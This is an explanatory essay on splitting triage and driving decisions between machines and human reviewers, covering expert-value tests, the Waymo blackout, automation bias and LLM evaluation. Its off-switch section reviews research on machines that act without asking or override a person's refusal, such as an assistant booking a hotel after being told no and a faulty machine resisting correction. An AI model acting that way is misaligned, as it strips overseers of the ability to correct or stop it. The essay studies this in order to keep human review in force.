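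The doctors were still less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients needed it, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might have removed the doctors from the decision and lost what they knew. However, the test doesn't account for treatment changing the outcome, so some of the patients sent home may have come back because they missed out on early care.

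Two patients almost never have identical X-rays, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a more general test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They choose a set of models and sort cases into groups within which none of the models can usefully predict the outcome. If an expert's judgements are still related to the outcome within a group, the expert adds something those models can't.

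They also prove a minimum size for the improvement. If the models' remaining predictive power is negligible, a simple formula based on the expert's judgement has a mean squared error at least 4 × *C*² lower than that of any of the models, where *C* is the covariance between judgement and outcome (a measure of how far they vary together). If half the patients in a group have an emergency, and a doctor says "emergency" for 80% of those and 30% of the others, the covariance is 0.125. Using the doctor's opinion therefore reduces the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.1875 or less.

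The main experiment used 500 chest X-rays, eight leading models and three radiologists. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, the three radiologists were about as good as the models. But all eight models labelled the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) "collapsed", and the radiologists could partly separate the real cases in this group from the false alarms. For example, the first radiologist cleared 43% of the group's healthy lungs and detected 84% of the collapsed ones.

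Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group. That is true on their measure, which is zero for any model that always gives the same answer, but it doesn't show that the hospital should let the radiologists decide. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 lungs were collapsed. The models called every lung collapsed, so they made 42 errors, all false alarms. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, which included missed cases. If a missed case is even 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, all three did worse than the models.

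Side information, such as a radiologist's opinion, is worth getting only when it can move a patient across the treatment threshold. Of the patients the first radiologist cleared, 49% had a collapsed lung, compared with 79% of the others, so the opinion can still be useful as evidence. But a hospital that treats everyone whose risk is above 17% will treat both groups anyway.

The later test also can't show whether experts have information the model lacks or make better use of the same information. These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a better model might have matched them without any new inputs. Both tests need many past cases with known outcomes, so neither can show what experts know about a new illness. A builder has to ask where the experts' extra knowledge comes from. If nurses do well because they can see how ill a patient looks, they will probably keep some of that advantage when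 the illness is new.

### When the objective is uncertain

So far, the machine has been told how bad each error is, and its uncertainty has been about the patient. Inverse reward design showed how a machine might also be uncertain whether its written objective is what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine is designed to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about how much the person values the action.

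For example, a machine that manages hospital beds could move a dying patient out of a single room to make space for someone else. The machine has no exact figure for how much the hospital values the family's privacy, so it gives the move a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Moving the patient without consulting anyone is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine passes the case to a nurse who always judges correctly, the move goes ahead only if it is worth +1, so passing the case on is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6 on average.

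Now suppose that the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.8 × *e* = 0.6 − 1.4*e*.

Asking the nurse is better than doing nothing only if *e* is below 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. If the nurse decided by tossing a coin, *e* would be 50% and asking would be worth −0.1.

The machine's willingness to ask also depends on how confident it is:

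| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking is best while the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.60 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, asking is never worse for the machine than acting alone or switching off, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking, and it risks a worse result if the person could be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

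In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what people wanted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to accept correction but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A machine made as uncertain as possible would keep asking about obviously good actions, or fail to recognise which actions to propose.

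### A machine with the wrong model of the person

Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine may wrongly treat a competent adult like the toddler because it overestimates how often that adult makes mistakes.

In the 90% row of the table, suppose the nurse errs 5% of the time but the machine estimates 25%. Asking is worth about 0.85, but the machine calculates 0.63, so it acts alone for an expected value of 0.70. The machine could easily overestimate the error rate this way if it lacked information the nurse had and counted the nurse's justified exceptions as errors.

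*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even slight doubt about a person's answer can lead a machine to act without asking. In its example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if her answer always reflects what she wants. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob calculates that it is better to book without asking.

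Neth points out that a machine may be willing to listen without being willing to obey. At a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob loses nothing by hearing what Alice says, but it will book the hotel even if she says no. This is reasonable if Rob's estimate of her preferences is good. But the off-switch game was meant to make machines safe without anyone having to specify those preferences correctly, and the result now depends on getting Rob's starting beliefs right. Neth adds that some other decision rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, can lead a machine to avoid asking at all, which matters for designs that rely on worst-case planning to be cautious.

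An error in the machine's objective can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a 10% chance of a programming mistake that reverses the sign of part of its objective. The machine's model doesn't allow for such a mistake. In half of the faulty cases, the machine takes an action that loses people 50 points, whatever they tell it to do. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because by its own calculation, stopping would certainly be worse.

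The result improves when the programmers build the machine to obey the switch. People can then follow a plan that earns 1 point when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But this protection also fails if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, well-checked component rather than on all of the machine's beliefs being correct.

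*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement among researchers about whether a machine should be able to overrule a mistaken person or whether this is a flaw. The toddler example supports the first view, and Carey's example supports the second. The examples differ in whether the machine's model of the person and the objective is right, which the machine can't fully check on its own. A machine that wrongly ignores nurses may do so with every patient, so it is safer to have a fixed rule that a nurse's request for review takes effect whatever the machine calculates.

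It is still worth building uncertainty into the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version in which the person and the machine have different information. Letting them exchange messages never lowers the payoff they can achieve together, but a limited exchange can make the machine defer less. This could happen if a short message from a nurse gave the bed machine enough information to make acting alone look better than waiting.

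### When imperfect alignment is good enough

A person must also decide whether to hand decisions to the machine in the first place. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, separates handing over every possible decision from handing over a particular kind. Handing over everything is rarely justified. If the person and the machine have the same values, it requires total trust, which means that whenever the person learns that the machine expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the person must then expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the paper proves that, under some technical assumptions, handing over everything requires that a person who knew exactly what the machine believed and valued would agree with its preferences between all the available actions.

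Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. The paper's example is a bet on rain, but the same reasoning applies to triage. A nurse thinks that every patient in a group has a 50% chance of an emergency. A machine gives some of them 60% and the others 40%. These probabilities are far too close to 50%, since everyone in the 60% group has an emergency and nobody in the 40% group does. If the referral threshold is between 40% and 60%, the machine makes every decision correctly. At any other threshold, it makes the same decisions as the nurse. The nurse therefore never does worse by handing over these referrals, despite knowing that the machine's probabilities are wrong.

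When a machine's values differ from a person's, the person has to weigh its better information against its different priorities. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it shut for 0. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob learns one number that isn't in the box before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average, 0.33 more than opening it herself. But half the time he values the contents 4 points more than she does, and half the time 3 points less. This difference in values lowers her average by 0.42, to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

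The paper's third consideration is reach, the decisions and options available to the machine. Alice can open three boxes, averaging 2, 0 and −1.67 points. She opens only boxes that don't lose points on average, so a box chosen at random is worth 0.67 points to her. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, averaging 2.5 and 5, which raises his figure to 1.9. Alice would do better letting him choose, even if she lost 1 point each time she did so. In triage, a machine that can book same-day clinic appointments might be worth using for that reason alone. Reach can also make things worse, for instance if the machine can prescribe drugs and does it badly.

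The paper's method for scoring these choices should be used with care, because its worked examples sometimes count an avoided loss as a gain. In one example, the paper recommends that Alice pay a cautious adviser $50 per decision. By ordinary expected value, the adviser's decisions bring in at most about $23, so Alice would do better not to pay the adviser and to leave the box shut.

A hospital can make the same comparison using its own ratio of harms. Suppose it considers a missed emergency 5 times as bad as a needless referral, but the only machine it can buy acts as if the ratio were 10 and can't be adjusted. The machine will refer patients whose risk of an emergency is between 9% and 17%, when by the hospital's ratio it shouldn't. If the harm of a needless referral counts as 1, referring a patient at 12% risk has an expected harm of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for not referring them, a difference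 of 0.28. If one patient in ten is like this, the mismatch adds an average harm of 0.028 per patient. The machine is still worth using if its better estimates reduce harm by 0.05 per patient compared with the nurses. But if an outbreak raises the share of these patients to four in ten, the added harm rises to 0.112, and the hospital should return these decisions to the nurses unless the machine's estimates have also become more valuable.

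## Making the handover work in practice

A hospital can return decisions to its nurses only if enough nurses are free to make them. The costs used so far are also valid only if the reviewer answers promptly and isn't misled by the machine. A failure in San Francisco shows what happens when too many cases need a person at once, and it is unusually well documented because a regulator asked for an explanation.

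### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and waits their turn. Sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

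Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and replies slowed, so some cars stood still at intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and worked faster to park or recall the cars.

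The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or nearly two per car. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says not all the stops happened at dark signals, because the count includes traffic jams, erratic driving by others and ordinary waits behind stationary vehicles. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later hearing, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

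*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city had records of at least four.

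The city accepts that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also says the records probably leave out many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. New rules in California require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and Transport Topics'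 *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

These changes should help in another blackout, but a setting for power cuts won't help with other surprises. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The 30-second rule also covers only calls from emergency workers, so a company could meet it while its own cars were still waiting for replies.

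### Why unfamiliar cases arrive together

Familiar difficulties tend to affect one car at a time. One car meets a badly parked lorry while another, across the city, meets a confusing road sign. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need help about once every 100 minutes, at unrelated times. Staff receive 10 requests a minute on average, and more than 20 in only about one minute in 600. A company that can answer 80 a minute seems to have far more staff than it needs.

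In a blackout, all the cars have the same problem at once. If each car now needs help every 10 minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute, but staff still clear only 80. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. The newest request then waits seven and a half minutes while staff clear the queue.

Small changes make a large difference to this queue:

| Change | Requests a minute | Cleared a minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the newest |
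|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10% more staff | 100 | 88 | 360 | 4.1 minutes |
| 10% fewer requests | 90 | 80 | 300 | 3.8 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 50 | 80 | 0 | none |

Acting early matters as well. After five minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 75 seconds. After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, 1,100 are waiting, and the newest will wait nearly 14 minutes. A real queue could grow faster, because stationary cars cause traffic jams, which may lead to more requests.

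An outbreak or a chemical leak would do the same to a triage service. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis model after nurses said there were too many. Distribution shift may have caused the increase, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so a model that flagged many more patients than usual was not necessarily wrong.

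A builder can't judge reviewer capacity from an average day. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that ratio is enough depends on how often the cars need help, both normally and in a crisis. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often this happens. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

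### What happens when nobody answers

Every system that passes cases to people needs a fallback for when no one replies in time. Several companies that Markey's office questioned said their cars typically pull over if they can't reach a remote worker promptly. In the blackout, some Waymo cars waited at the intersection. Waiting is a cautious choice for one car, but when many cars do it, they can block streets that ambulances need. The builder should therefore ask what would happen if every machine used the fallback at the same time.

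For an ordinary patient, a triage machine can fall back on whichever of its two decisions has the lower expected loss. This is less safe for an unfamiliar patient, because the machine's probability estimate may be badly wrong. Referring all such patients could overwhelm the emergency department during an outbreak, while keeping them all at home could leave many emergencies untreated. A third option is to hold them in a supervised waiting area and recheck their vital signs every 15 minutes. This depends less on the machine's estimate, although the waiting area will eventually fill up.

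The order of the queue also matters. If 30 of the 600 waiting requests are urgent and staff can pick them out, they can answer all 30 in less than half a minute. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage-type system to decide which operational problems to handle first. In a hospital, the machine would probably have to sort the queue, and it might put the patients from the chemical leak at the back because they look like ordinary asthma cases. Some reviews should therefore go to patients chosen at random or by how long they have waited.

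### Whether the reviewer decides well

A prompt answer can still be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the worker replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, later assured Senator Ed Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin had followed the worker's wrong answer.

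In that case the person misled the machine, but a machine can also mislead a reviewer who sees its prediction before deciding. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They showed 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases and asked them to rate their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants saw the vital signs and test results with no AI help, an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

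*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' ratings of concern separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means that participants were, on average, more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies. For example, if participants without AI gave emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients 3, the difference would be 4 points. A 120% fall would turn this into −0.8.

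The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses judged easily without it, so in principle each could have corrected the other. Instead, its misleading predictions made the nurses' judgements of those cases worse. The notes on relevant data didn't prevent this, even when the data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

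Most participants were students reading past cases on a screen, so experienced nurses at the bedside might be better at resisting a bad prediction. The figures also describe the best and worst predictions rather than a typical shift. But they show how an average could hide the danger. If 90% of predictions improved judgement by 60% and the other 10% worsened it by 110%, judgement would still improve by 43% on average. The hospital would see a clear benefit, even though its nurses would have lost all ability to recognise emergencies in one patient out of ten.

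Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions in one experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

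People can also give a machine too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, but patients' histories did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

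This second error, counting the same evidence twice, can make a radiologist overconfident. Suppose a disease has odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the machine's prediction already reflects the shadow and the radiologist counts it again, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, a case should usually go to either the radiologist or the machine alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the machine's prediction.

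Both radiology results show people failing to adjust their trust to how much the machine adds on a particular case, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. For unfamiliar patients, I expect the overreliance seen in the mammography study to matter more, because the machine's advice is most likely to be wrong for them.

### Showing confidence in a form people can use

A confidence figure is supposed to tell the reviewer when to trust the machine. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even a perfectly calibrated figure can fail to do this, because the reviewer also has an opinion. An invented example shows how. A machine gives 100 patients a 40% chance of an emergency and another 100 a 60% chance. A nurse is worried about half the patients in each group:

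| Machine's figure | Emergencies when the nurse is not worried | Emergencies when the nurse is worried | Emergencies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 60% |

In this example, the machine is perfectly calibrated and the nurse's worry is a good sign of danger, but among patients who don't worry the nurse, those given a higher risk figure by the machine are safer. This could happen if the machine gave 60% to patients with a fast heart rate, and the nurse wasn't worried about some of them because they had just run up the stairs. If missing a dangerous case is three times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, patients should be referred when their risk is above 25%. Among the patients who don't worry the nurse, those with the lower figure are above this threshold and those with the higher figure are below it, so the best policy is to refer the first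 group and send the second home. A sensible nurse would be unlikely to discover this policy, because it means trusting the machine's warning less when it is stronger.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the machine separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, the nurse would first record whether she was worried, and the machine would then show 20%, 30%, 50% or 100%. A higher figure would now always mean a higher risk. Their experiments on four tasks, using data from real people, suggest this kind of alignment may lead to better decisions. But the method needs past cases for every combination, so it can't correct the figure for a new kind of patient.

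Showing what the machine has not checked may be more useful for such patients. A screen that reads "based on temperature and heart rate; medicines not checked" would remind a nurse to ask about beta-blockers. The nursing study gives a reason to leave out the large red bar, since people may ignore everything next to it.

### Harder cases and less practice

Reviewers need skill even with better displays, and automation may gradually reduce that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. People also have to take over when something goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine work, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also pointed out that people are poor at watching for rare faults, so asking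 them to monitor the machine doesn't keep them ready.

In triage, a nurse who once assessed 40 patients a shift might see only the four that the machine passes on. Those four would be harder to assess than average, and the nurse would have fewer ordinary patients to compare them with. This could weaken the nurse's ability to notice that a case is odd, which Kahneman and Klein consider a mark of expertise.

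Some evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It also followed doctors for only a few months, and provides little evidence on whether practice would restore the skill.

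Bainbridge's argument is weaker where the machine frees people to do more of the difficult work. A specialist who sees four difficult patients a day instead of one may get better at difficult cases, if someone reports back on how those patients fared. The argument is strongest for events such as the chemical leak, which are too rare for anyone to practise handling at work.

### Choosing between remedies

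Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's advice protects their independent judgement. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down. Deciding first therefore seems to reduce reliance on the machine without helping reviewers tell good advice from bad. This makes it reasonable for unfamiliar cases, but a poor choice for familiar cases on which the machine is more accurate than the reviewer.

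This remedy does not prevent a queue. A hospital can keep extra staff on call, but the surge in the invented example brings ten times the normal number of requests, and few organisations could pay that many people to wait. Staff brought in at short notice may also make more mistakes. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper. Waymo's new setting lets staff mark a blackout once for a whole region instead of confirming it for each car. Similarly, after a chemical leak, a senior doctor could instruct the triage machine to have every new arrival from the affected building examined for gas exposure.

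One wrong instruction affects every patient it covers, so the doctor should limit it to a particular place and time, and staff should keep examining some of these patients individually. An instruction like this also works only after someone has noticed that the cases share a cause, so an alert for a sudden rise in similar requests is worth having even if it sometimes gives a false alarm.

Practice cases help prevent the loss of skill. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* lists training and exposure among what clinicians need to maintain their skills. Nurses could assess a random 5% of ordinary patients without the machine. If a review costs 0.10, this adds only 0.005 per patient on average, plus the cost of any extra mistakes. Rare events need simulation instead. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, so training should teach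 general ways of investigating a problem as well as responses to known ones.

San Francisco wants regulators to make driverless-car companies join the city in exercises of this kind, and to require larger plans for larger fleets. The city had a warning six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The problem was resolved only after the mayor sent a text message. An exercise with many stationary cars and several dispatchers calling at once could have shown that the hotline would fail under heavy demand. A hospital can run a similar exercise by sending its reviewers a hundred invented patients in an hour, including a few for whom the machine makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

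## Testing agreement on cases outside the training data

An exercise like that tests the reviewers and the queue, but the builder also has to test the machine's own decisions about unfamiliar patients. The usual check, on a random sample held back from the training records, hardly covers these patients. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 records, and five of them describe patients with a serious infection whose pulse stayed normal because of a beta-blocker. If the builder holds back a random tenth of the records, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of the five. If it includes one, a machine that gets this patient wrong can still agree with the doctors on 4,999 patients out of 5,000. The sample can't include any kind of patient who is missing from the records.

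### Holding back a hospital or a year

The builder can hold back every record from one hospital or one period instead of a random sample. Williams and colleagues, for example, trained an admissions model on two years of visits and tested it on the next six. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compares 30 language models on an internal and an external group of patients, using Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals 1 only if each model gets the same score in both groups. If every model scored 10 points lower on the external patients, and the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 10, an ordinary correlation would be 1 but Lin's coefficient would be 0.67.

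Testing a system at a second hospital covers only the ways that hospital happens to differ from the one that supplied the training data. If both have few patients on beta-blockers, a good result doesn't show whether the system agrees with experts on those patients. If the result is bad, the tester still has to find out which of the many differences between the hospitals caused it.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to test it on cases published after its training data ended. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, using 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these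 percentages imply that only 34 cases were newer, so the results are compatible with a fall of more than 20 percentage points. A newly published case can also describe a familiar illness, so testing on newer cases is a better check for memorised answers than for how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of patient.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester who suspects that a fact matters can change it and keep the rest of the case the same. For example, a man with a fever and a normal pulse would appear twice in the test, once with a beta-blocker in his notes and once without. Experts first say whether the decision should change, because a machine can go wrong by ignoring an important fact or by reacting to an irrelevant one. This method can identify the cause of an error, but it covers only the facts that someone thought to change.

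Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between triage nurses and patients. A language model had written 425 of the conversations from emergency records, and two clinicians wrote another 50. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, and again at four later points. The researchers compared the ratings with each case's assigned urgency level, using a version of kappa that counts an error of four levels as 16 times as serious as an error of one.

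The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the complete written record. All of them did worse with the conversations, and reading more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Deleting the opening complaint changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21, but deleting parts of the later conversation made almost no difference. The later turns contained useful information, and Claude and GPT-5.5 could list the warning signs in them when asked. Yet the typical probability of the right level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on, in the four models whose probabilities the researchers measured.

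Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But when they moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores returned to normal. The models therefore seem to depend more on the complaint's content than on its position, and a hospital probably couldn't solve the problem by having nurses ask for the complaint last.

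In another experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before giving a rating. Three clinicians did the same for 50 of the generated conversations. They tended to wait until late in the conversation and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Most models decided earlier, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. The clinicians' scores might be lower with real patients, because a language model had written these conversations around a known urgency level. Switching on extended reasoning, which was off in the models' main tests, made the four larger models worse.

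### Cases that defeat the habitual answer

A tester can also write cases in which the obvious answer is wrong. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar-looking problem leads people to use a familiar method that doesn't fit. In one question, the patient takes blood thinners, a common cause of bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. Another is about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

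Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%; both date from around the end of 2024. The models were overconfident in that they repeated the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justified.

The researchers decided the right answers themselves, without using patients' outcomes or a panel's judgements, although three physicians had reviewed the questions. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five people tested were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of those correctly, so people can also become fixed on a familiar answer. Kim and colleagues accept that such questions are unlikely to arise in practice, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that a model would misjudge about half of a hospital's unusual patients. The test is more useful for finding a weakness and checking whether a later version of a model still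 has it. The questions are now public, so later models may have trained on them, and a tester would need to write new ones.

Fifty-three of the questions included an option to seek more information. Models often have to be prompted to do this. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a framework called BODHI, which raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. A test of only incomplete cases would give full marks to a model that always asks a question, so it should also include cases where waiting for an answer would harm the patient.

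### The script concordance test

A single correct answer doesn't suit cases on which experts disagree. Like DARPA's programme, the script concordance test compares each answer with the spread of a panel's answers. The test-taker reads a short case and a hypothesis about it, then learns a new fact and says how far it changes the hypothesis. Answers run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts has already answered the same question, and the usual scoring rule is

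credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer.

In an invented item, a woman arrives wheezing and short of breath, and the hypothesis is an asthma attack. The new fact is that two colleagues from her office arrived with the same symptoms in the past hour. Ten experts answer:

| Effect on the hypothesis of asthma | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
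| −1, less likely | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| 0, no change | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| +1 or +2, more likely | 0 | 0 |

The ten experts would average 0.76 on this item, so a machine can score well below 100% and still be as good as the panel. A machine that always found the most popular answer would score 100%, although it would never reproduce the panel's disagreement. The panel can also be wrong. If seven experts had chosen 0, two had chosen −1 and one, a toxicologist, had chosen −2, a machine that agreed with the toxicologist would get 1/7 credit, or 0.14, even if the cause turned out to be gas.

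In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a test of ten language models in *NEJM AI*. It had 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives scores for five of the models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). The models with extra training in reasoning matched or outperformed the students on several of the exams, but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

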